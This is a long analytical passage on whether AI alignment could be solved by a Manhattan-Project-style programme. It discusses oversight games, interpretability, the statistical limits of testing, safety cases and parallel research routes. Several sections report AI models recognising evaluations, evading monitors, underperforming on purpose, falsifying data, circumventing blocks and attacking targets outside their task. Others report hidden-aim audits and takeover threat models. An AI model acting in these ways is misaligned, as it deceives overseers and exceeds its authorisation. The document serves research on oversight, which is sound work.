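Players with equal ratings each win half the time, while a Houdini 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven.

Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. The researchers compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off once the model played perfectly. Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

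The researchers then tried four games closer to real supervision. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for sabotage hidden by the Houdini, and in Wargames a simulated AI tries to escape from the company that built it. Debate was the most encouraging, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained nothing. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. More capable Houdinis did not hide their sabotage any better, but more of their sabotaged programs worked.

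Overseers could also work in a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only about 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

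These numbers are valuable because they could be proven wrong. Anyone could take two newer models, predict from their general ratings how often one would catch the other, and then have them play the games. But the paper tested only single steps, so its figures for chains are extrapolations. The researchers also told the models to act as villains, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

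The same paper proposes a more ambitious quantity, the "Compton constant", for the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. The name comes from a story, possibly invented, that Arthur Compton estimated the chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If each yearly round of oversight carried a 10% risk of permanent failure, the chance that humans were still in control would fall to half after about six and a half years. Fermi could measure k in a small stack, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can only estimate the Compton constant from games.

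### Reading a model's concepts

Interpretability researchers look for theory inside the network. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens measures how much each pattern of activity inside a model affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. According to the commentary *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), this identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize".

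The team calls these patterns the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe and reason with, unlike the part that adjusts their posture without their noticing. When the concept "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced thinking abilities.

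That claim could have failed, because Claude might have gone on reasoning as before. Outsiders can try the method: *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compared the findings with the theory of the brain that inspired them. They discussed the work with one of its authors while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is well informed but not fully independent.

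Researchers might be able to use the lens to detect that a model is considering a forbidden shortcut before it acts. But most of a model's processing happens outside the J-space, so finding nothing there would not rule out problems elsewhere. The lens also measures only models that already exist, so predicting how a much larger one will behave would require an additional theory.

### Concepts that any mind would share

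John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is trying to develop the basic theory that the field lacks. In *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly updates, he argues that engineers usually do well only where they already have solid theory. He is studying why very different minds might divide the world into the same concepts.

His main example is a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their motion grows until only a few totals are still known, such as the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. A superintelligence would have to predict the gas from the same totals a person uses. If the concepts that matter for alignment are natural in this sense, researchers could find them inside a network and direct the system towards them.

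Wentworth's group has mathematical results about which information survives over long distances and times. For a gas, these results could identify the quantities that matter, but they provide little information about the laws that connect those quantities. Wentworth thinks it is even less clear how networks store such concepts. One reader doubted the whole approach, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human-like mind, and thought Wentworth was generalising from too few examples.

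Wentworth checks his mathematics against ordinary physical systems, which could show it to be wrong. But his research programme does not yet make numerical predictions that an experiment on an AI system could contradict. It has no equation for a mind comparable to the one physicists use to calculate a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Without a theory, estimates of how hard alignment will be vary enormously. A diagram by Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, shows the range on a scale with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is a famous mathematical question, posed in 1971, about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The value of a crash programme depends on where alignment falls:

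| Difficulty | What success would take | What a crash programme would add |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Routine fixes | Almost nothing |
| Steam engine | Long trial and repair by many engineers | Some speed, though companies would do much of the work anyway |
| Apollo | A vast amount of work that managers can divide | A great deal |
| P versus NP | An idea that nobody has had | Little, because extra staff may not find it sooner |
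| Impossible | Nothing would be enough | At best, evidence for stopping |

Readers of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagreed about whether its scale, which runs from the steam engine through Apollo to P versus NP, measures total effort or the kind of difficulty involved. Total effort can't explain why P versus NP ranks above Apollo, since far fewer people have worked on it, because few are able to contribute. For problems harder than Apollo, it is unclear whether more money would lead to any progress.

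The lower end of the difficulty scale may also be less safe than it looks. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said that if developers only have to train away easily detectable bad behaviour, alignment is in the trivial or steam engine range and he does not expect them to fail. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this using the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove into a wall. An AI company could likewise align one model, find that its methods fail on a much more capable one, and have no chance to try again. It could also skip alignment work it knew how to do because a competitor was close behind.

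A reader answered that developers will train many intermediate systems before they reach superintelligence, so a method that has worked on several of them probably won't fail suddenly on the next. This argument is reasonable if the steps between systems are small. It doesn't address a company that skips the work, but a research programme wouldn't help much there either, because that company would need more time or a rule against rushing.

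A crash programme is partly a bet that alignment is about as hard as Apollo was. Its advocates do not need to be certain of this, since the stakes could justify spending on a modest chance that they are right. But they need some reason to think that researchers can divide the problem into parts, and the effort spent so far cannot provide one.

### Signs that a large project would work

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell that general AI was one Manhattan Project away, and their tests also suit alignment. They say a field reaches the "runway" when its researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining questions clearly enough for a massive project to answer them within several years. They argue that even if the United States had devoted 40% of its national income to building a bomb in 1932, it would probably not have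 had one by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the work.

They list six signs of a runway and admit the list is rough. Of these, alignment does best on parallelism, or how many approaches people can pursue at once. The Alignment Project alone funded 60 projects.

Researchers can quickly test a training method on today's models, but they cannot yet test whether it will work on a superintelligence.

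The comparison is weaker on capital intensiveness, the degree to which progress depends on things money can buy, such as computers, rather than on new ideas. Resolution's founders admit that experienced researchers are scarce. AI companies hope their own systems will do alignment research, so that spending on computing power would produce research. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that nobody knows how to tell whether such research is working, and that handing more of it to AI makes this harder to judge.

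Alignment research does worst on the two signs closest to fission theory. The first is a set of sub-problems whose solutions would together solve the whole problem. *Giving AIs safe motivations* divides the work into four steps, but says that the first three need significant scientific progress and that the result is not a detailed plan. The second is what Levin and Maas call a production function, which shows how much progress a given amount of money, computing or data will produce. Engels and colleagues relate successful oversight to a model's general ability, but nobody can say how much another billion dollars would improve oversight.

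The last sign is the behavior of well-informed people. In 2020 Levin and Maas took the lack of multibillion-dollar annual budgets at AI laboratories as evidence that general AI was not yet on the runway. Laboratories now have such budgets, which suggests that investors think capabilities research can use that much money. Spending is weaker evidence about alignment, because a company might spend little on it for lack of profit rather than lack of ideas. Resolution's $160 million shows that one funder saw a use for more money, but Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence suggests the field isn't ready for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

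Successful predictions would be better evidence that alignment is ready for a crash programme. Researchers could use today's models to forecast how often overseers, including chains of several overseers, will catch misbehaviour by the next generation. They could publish the forecasts before those models exist and let outsiders check them. Soares suggested other demonstrations, such as writing by hand small programs that do what a network learned to do, or identifying strange failures before anyone sees them. OpenAI worked out the patterns behind the Hugging Face break-in only after it happened. If several independent teams could make such predictions as models grew, and agreed on which problems remained, a government would have good reason to think that alignment mainly lacked money. Repeated failures would suggest that alignment is more like P versus NP, and that the field needs new ideas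 before it needs a crash programme.

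## Whether alignment can be shown to have succeeded

Even if alignment were ready for a crash programme, a government would need some way to tell when the programme had succeeded. The builders of the atomic bomb could settle that question with a single test. Nobody has designed such a test for alignment, and there are good reasons to think nobody can.

### What the Trinity test proved

Before dawn on July 16, 1945, scientists from Los Alamos exploded a plutonium bomb on a steel tower in the New Mexico desert. They had bet on the size of the blast, with guesses ranging from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual blast was equivalent to roughly 20,000 tons. People more than a hundred miles away saw the flash, and the Army falsely told the public that an ammunition dump had exploded.

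Two days before the Trinity test, Los Alamos fired a copy of the bomb's explosive shell with no plutonium inside, and the readings suggested that the real bomb would fail. The physicist Hans Bethe rechecked the theory and found that a perfect implosion would have produced the same readings, so the rehearsal could not show whether the bomb would work. The explosion showed that it did, and nobody had to take Oppenheimer's word for it. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who was secretly passing the design to the Soviet Union, saw the same explosion as his colleagues and could draw the same conclusion.

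The Trinity test showed that a bomb design had worked once. Physicists expected a second bomb of the same design to work because they understood why the first had. An American crew dropped that bomb on Nagasaki 24 days after the test.

Los Alamos did not test the Hiroshima bomb because its design, which fired one piece of uranium-235 into another, was simple enough for its builders to trust their measurements of the parts. They also had no uranium-235 to spare for a test. The bomb worked as they expected, but its first full trial was the attack on Hiroshima.

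Dozens of earlier American nuclear tests also failed to prevent a bad surprise on March 1, 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers had predicted an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would play almost no part in the reaction, but fast neutrons split it and produced more fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died.

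The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. Scientists take weapons apart, test the components, and run computer simulations that they check against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. The directors of the weapons laboratories report each year on whether the stockpile still works. They can have good grounds for confidence without a decisive test because they have a theory of how the weapons work, a large record of past tests, and designs that stay close to ones already tested. Alignment researchers have only partial theories, and each new generation of models is a new design.

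### Four ways a good result can mislead

A bomb has to work once, whereas an aligned system has to keep behaving well in every situation people put it in, including ones nobody has imagined. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, points out that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that every serious problem is gone. Testing has the same limit for bridges and medicines, though, and people trust those.

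A few months before GPT-4 came out, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI is harder to test than most things. He wished AI safety were like car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of a real crash, a faulty steering wheel will probably show up on a quiet road, and the worst case is usually a few accidents followed by a recall. He gave four reasons why a good test result might mean less for an AI system.

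Holden Karnofsky named one obstacle to measuring AI safety after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while he was running a sophisticated doping operation. Suppose a developer catches its system deceiving people, changes the training, and then catches it less often. The system may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at working out when someone would catch it, and the developer would see the same improvement in all three cases. Oppenheimer's staff never had this problem, because a plutonium bomb cannot deceive the people testing it.

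Even a system that behaves well under human control might behave differently once it had the power to escape that control. Karnofsky compared this to King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. He also discussed Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel engines to switch on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guessed that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on the road and examine the software. Nobody can safely test whether an AI system would seize power by giving it a real chance to do so.

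*Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the failure that advocates of a crash programme fear most, in which superintelligent agents could permanently disempower humanity and might be motivated to do so once they had the chance. A researcher can put a model in a simulation where it appears to have that chance. But if the model recognises the simulation, the result is weak evidence of how it would act in the real case, and removing all doubt would require giving it a real chance to disempower humanity.

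Karnofsky's third reason was that the systems researchers most wanted to study did not exist yet. He compared this to studying human medicine with only laboratory mice, and noted that few systems then seemed to deceive their supervisors. This part of his argument is now the most outdated. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, and the company now measures several kinds of deception in each new model. Karnofsky expected the problem to be temporary, but he worried that by the time researchers had the right systems to study, companies would already be copying them and using them everywhere.

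His last reason concerned systems far beyond human ability, which he compared to first contact with extraterrestrials. Such systems might coordinate so well that people could not use one to supervise another, or they might alter their own workings to mislead anyone trying to read them. Castle Bravo is a milder example of this difficulty. Its designers had a good theory and plenty of tests, but they still went wrong when they built something new. They could at least see the size of the explosion, whereas a superintelligence that had only learned to look safe might give no sign of a problem.

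### When the model recognises the test

When Karnofsky wrote, the idea that a system might behave well because people were watching was mostly speculation. Researchers now measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it seemed to be in a test. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

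OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's strongest model in September, gives the clearest figures. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each carry out the next step in a simulated workspace. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work.

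The rates were much higher in tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. Astra's rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning, and it rose to 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as possible. Apollo had three days with the model and could read its reasoning on two of them. Given the short time and the high awareness, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

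These figures cover only what a model writes down. OpenAI acknowledges in its research that reasoning about graders and oversight may not stay visible as training continues. Astra's reasoning also contains less incriminating material than Sol's did. A future model could therefore appear less aware of being evaluated because it had stopped writing about it.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task, for example by creating fake identities to get malicious code into a public software project. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had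 worked out that the targets were fake, the test makes it look worse than it is. The institute could not yet tell whether this was the case. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

There is some evidence that the improvement from Sol to Astra was real. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in the simulated office work, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every case in which either model visibly suspected a test. That makes it less likely that Astra scored well only by spotting tests. But OpenAI could not leave out cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

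### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a model could not recognise tests at all. Testers would still face a problem of arithmetic. If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent, then

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)^n

If testers run 3,000 trials and see no failures, they can calculate the highest failure rate, p, that would still give a 5% chance of that result. Solving (1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05 gives p of about 0.001. They can then say with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once per thousand uses on average, which would still allow 1,000 failures in a million uses.

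| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Statistically, the single success of the Trinity test proved almost nothing, since a bomb design that failed nineteen times in twenty could have passed. Physicists could conclude much more because their theory implied that another bomb built the same way would behave the same way. Without such a theory, testers need more trials, and ruling out very rare failures soon takes millions.

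Rare failures are also easy to miss in practice. Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17%. Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

The bound also holds only if real use resembles the trials. In one version of the AI Security Institute's security challenges, the instructions did not mention internet access, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions put the internet off limits, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Someone who had tested only the stricter wording would have badly underestimated the risk for customers who wrote vaguer instructions.

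A million uses of one model are also not a million separate gambles, because every copy has the same weights. An input that makes one copy fail will probably make others fail too, and a criminal who finds such an input can use it repeatedly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also influenced one another. A thousand copies making the same mistake together might be intolerable even in office work, where a thousand scattered mistakes might be acceptable.

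### Showing that a system has failed

Some people reply that developers don't need to prove success as long as they can detect failure and act on it. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to describe its actions accurately, and that it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

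The company made this decision although a commercial rival was close behind, so it evidently took the tests seriously. The decision also suggests that evaluation awareness had not made testing useless, because GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved visibly enough for the company to stop it. Tests can also rank models. When OpenAI blocked an action with a warning, Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. When OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in the hardest hacking tasks, Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

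Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a longer explanation that seeing zero failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The shortcut test covered only two planted services and one unusual kind of task.

A company's response to a failed test matters as much as the test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI kept the base model underneath GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions, and planned to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. As in the situation Karnofsky described, if the next model passes, the training may have fixed the problem or may have taught the model to avoid getting caught. Testers can reduce this risk by building new tests after training has ended, as OpenAI did for some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

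OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it scrapped an earlier update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the model's safety report, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. The scores alone are not enough to confirm that or rule it out.

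### Hiding a flaw and asking someone to find it

Another way to judge a test is to train a model with a deliberate flaw and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the software that rated its answers, including absurd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its hidden aim. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

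This kind of exercise measures how often auditors catch a real problem, which ordinary testing does not. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden aim, and auditors would find such an aim three times in four. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. That is a useful reduction, but it leaves far more doubt than remained about whether the plutonium bomb would work after the Trinity test.

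Auditors do less well when a model underperforms on purpose. In a later exercise, which included researchers from the AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, some of which did this in certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, the model evaded monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could also make the model write less of it.

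A weakness of these exercises is that a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in training. Anthropic's flaw came from documents that its researchers had written, which auditors with access to the training data could search for. A natural flaw might leave no such evidence in the data. Auditors could partly address this by testing themselves on flaws that developers found by accident in older models, as long as they weren't told what the flaws were.

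### Safety cases and formal proof

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often have to justify a system they cannot test to destruction. They write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers can challenge each step of the argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

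In a safety case for an AI system, the developer might argue that the system is too weak to cause a disaster, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would not try. The first claim gets harder to make as models improve. Developers can test the second fairly directly, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its own secured systems. This is closer to a bomb test than most alignment work is, because a successful escape is easy to see. But OpenAI relies on isolation mainly during training, and accepts that safety has to depend more on alignment once a model has wide access to the outside world. The safety case then rests mostly on the claim that the model would not try to cause a disaster, which is the hardest of the three to test.

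Safety cases also differ from Trinity in who has to be convinced. The people who know a model best work for the company that wants to sell it, and outsiders may get only a few days with it. A safety case makes the company's reasoning easier to examine, but it still needs a reviewer with the time and access to check it and the authority to reject it. A government programme could employ such reviewers.

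A mathematical proof would avoid the limits of sampling because it covers every case. Programmers have proved that some small, critical pieces of software meet their specifications. In 2009 a team in Australia did this for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, with a proof of about 200,000 lines. Nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for "does what people intend", and even with one, the results that Großmann cites suggest that no general method could check whether a large neural network meets it.

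Some groups are therefore trying to build systems that are easier to reason about. Singh describes two of them. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit, wants safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. The startup Conjecture has investigated a design that limits what a system can do and makes it reason in ways people can follow. Proof may also work for the parts around a model, such as the software that isolates it. Such a proof would support the claim that controls would stop a dangerous system, if its assumptions about the hardware held, but it would leave open whether the system was aligned.

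### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could find out fairly soon whether tests for ordinary misbehaviour can be trusted. OpenAI now monitors Astra's tool use for outside customers as well as its own staff. It could publish the failure rates its simulations predict for a new model, and later the rates it finds in real use, with outside auditors checking both. If the predictions held for several generations, even as models became better at recognising tests, researchers would have good reason to trust a clean result. If models regularly failed more often than predicted, evaluation awareness would be one likely explanation.

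Blind audits could show how well people detect hidden aims in AI models. Developers would have to repeat the audits with each new generation of models, include some models with no planted flaw so that auditors could not assume every model had one, and publish the failures along with the successes.

Nobody could check a prediction about a takeover by a superintelligence against the real case and then correct it. Confidence in its safety would have to come from a theory that had been tested on weaker systems and that explained why the results should carry over to stronger ones. The weapons laboratories have relied on such a theory since 1992, but their earlier prediction of Castle Bravo's yield, for a new design, was wrong by a factor of two and a half.

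## Whether pursuing several routes at once hedges the risk

A government that cannot tell which alignment method will work could fund several at once and hope that one succeeds. The Manhattan Project is the standard example of this strategy. Whether it would reduce the risk for alignment depends on whether the methods are different enough from one another.

### How the project bought insurance

In the spring of 1942 James Conant, a chemist and Vannevar Bush's deputy, counted five ways to make the material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. A centrifuge would spin uranium gas at high speed, gaseous diffusion would push the gas through porous barriers, and electromagnetic separation would bend beams of uranium with magnets. The other two made plutonium in reactors that used graphite or heavy water.

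Conant wrote to Bush that all five methods of producing fissile material looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might put some six months or a year behind. He warned that anyone who dropped a method then might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The letter appears in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), a study of how the Manhattan Project was managed. Lenfle describes all five as ways of separating uranium, but two of them were reactors.

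The project's leaders dropped the centrifuge in November 1942, after repeated failures of its motors and bearings, and kept heavy water as a small back-up. They built the other three at full scale. In 1944 they added thermal diffusion, the Navy's method, which separates uranium by keeping it between a hot surface and a cold one. The costs below are approximate and run to the end of 1945:

| Route | Cost | What it produced | What became of it |
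|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Uranium enriched to about 89% uranium-235, the last step before the bomb | Mostly closed by the end of 1946 |
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Uranium enriched to about 23% | Became the main American method after the war |
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Uranium enriched from 0.7% to about 0.9% | Closed in September 1945 |
| Graphite reactors at Hanford | $390 million | Plutonium for the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb | Kept running and expanded |
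| Centrifuge | Small | Nothing usable during the war | Became the world's main enrichment method decades later |

The project picked methods that engineers could get working by 1945. That was all it needed, even though the centrifuge's later success shows that these methods were not the best technology.

Until the middle of 1944, the project's leaders treated the routes as competitors. By then none of the uranium plants had reached the required enrichment, and the simple gun design later used at Hiroshima had proved unworkable with plutonium. Los Alamos had too little enriched uranium for its uranium design and no design that could use its growing supply of plutonium.

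Thermal diffusion could not make bomb material alone, but Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly before the other plants took over. Raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to 0.9% put nearly a quarter more uranium-235 into every ton that went on to the next plant. Groves had the thermal plant built next to the gaseous diffusion plant's power station, which supplied it. A committee at Oak Ridge kept changing the order of the plants as each came into use. By April 1945 it had settled on thermal diffusion first, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation, and the three plants, which had each been disappointing on their own, together made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

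Los Alamos had also hedged, though on a smaller scale. Most of its weapon designers had worked on a plutonium gun, because a gun that worked with plutonium would need only minor changes to work with uranium. A small group studied implosion as a back-up, and an even smaller one studied the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war. When the plutonium gun failed in July 1944, Oppenheimer took about two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. He could spare the people because the uranium gun by then needed only ordinary engineering.

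Implosion was far from ready. The explosives had to squeeze the plutonium core evenly from every side, which nobody had done before, and some scientists doubted that it was possible. The laboratory tried several approaches to each part of the problem and did not settle on a design until about the end of February 1945. Oppenheimer also kept open the option of returning to the plutonium gun, in case the measurements that ruled it out were mistaken. He told Groves on July 18, 1944, that for the next month the laboratory should be able to go back to the gun without losing more than a month's work.

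### Why the insurance paid

Economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, studied this strategy in the 1950s. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, used the atomic bomb as an example and argued that parallel routes make most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which route is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Because first estimates of a project's cost and performance are unreliable, he thought a manager should start several projects and drop some as the estimates improve. He did not consider this wasteful duplication, because the designs were different.

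The Manhattan Project was an extreme case by Nelson's standard. Its leaders built full-size plants instead of cheap prototypes because they thought they had no time to try one method after another. Nelson added that if time is not very important, it is better to do more background research before developing anything. Barnett and Scher's argument for a halt is similar.

Lenfle thinks that Nelson and later writers missed part of what happened when they treated parallel routes as a race in which a manager eventually picks the winner. In 1944 Groves and Oppenheimer instead combined routes, moved people between them and added one they had earlier passed over. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, contrast this with Polaris, the American submarine-launched missile programme, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process.

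Managers could combine the uranium plants because each took in uranium and put out uranium with a higher percentage of uranium-235. They could compare the plants by that percentage and connect them without redesigning any of them. Plutonium could not go through the uranium plants, so the two materials stayed separate, but either could be used to make the agreed product, an atomic bomb.

Combining the Manhattan Project's routes took someone who could see all the work and move resources around. In Lenfle's account, only a few people could, chiefly Groves and Oppenheimer. Programs that give grants to many separate groups, such as Britain's Alignment Project, have no such person.

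The routes also failed for different reasons. Magnets shorted out in the electromagnetic plant, the makers of the gaseous diffusion plant struggled to produce a barrier that could survive a corrosive gas, and xenon stopped the first Hanford reactor. None of these problems made the others more likely. But all the routes assumed that a fast chain reaction was possible in a piece of metal small enough for an aircraft to carry. If that had been false, every plant would have been useless, and a sixth route would not have helped. Physicists had done much of the work of ruling out that scientific failure before the project hedged against engineering failures.

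### Five routes and one shared assumption

Suppose a government funds five alignment methods, each with a 20% chance of success, and needs only one to work. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 67%

Now suppose that all five depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each method still has a 20% chance overall, so its chance is 40% if the assumption is true and zero if it is false. The chance that at least one succeeds is

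0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.4)^5) = 46%

Adding more methods of the same kind soon stops helping:

| Number of methods | Chance of at least one success, if independent | Chance if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | Just under 50% |

Five methods that share the assumption are slightly less likely to include one that works than three independent methods are. A sixth method of the same kind would raise the chance that at least one works from 46% to 48%, while an independent method with the same 20% chance would raise it to 57%. Even an independent method with a 5% chance would add slightly more than the sixth similar one. A funder who ranks proposals by their individual chances of success will therefore tend to fund too little variety.

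The percentages are illustrations, because nobody knows the real chances. The calculation also assumes that one success is enough. If alignment is several problems that each need their own solution, as Großmann suspects, five routes to five different problems don't hedge the risk, because all five must succeed. With a 20% chance each, that would happen about once in 3,000 attempts. A programme would need several routes to each problem.

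### Which alignment methods share weaknesses

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards that operate together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion, but if the techniques always fail together, ten are no safer than one. Dung and Mai therefore examine which techniques would fail under the same conditions.

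Three of the techniques train a model on judgements of its answers, which come from people (human feedback), another AI system (AI feedback), or a weaker supervisor that the model is meant to surpass (weak-to-strong generalisation). The others include LawZero's Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals, and debate between AI systems. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

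Dung and Mai asked whether each technique might fail under several conditions. One is a sudden jump in capabilities, and another is a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. AI systems might also collude, or checking an answer might turn out to be as hard as producing it. Emergent misalignment is a recently discovered problem in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other areas. Lastly, good behaviour learned in training might not carry over to new situations. Their answers for six of the seven techniques are:

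| Technique | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking as hard as doing | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Fails | Fails | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Fails | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
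| Representation engineering | Safe | Fails | Safe | Safe | Safe | Fails |
| Scientist AI | May fail | Safe | Unclear | Safe | Safe | Safe |

"Fails" here means only that the condition gives the technique a real chance of failing. They also thought iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, would avoid several of these weaknesses but require a lot of human labour.

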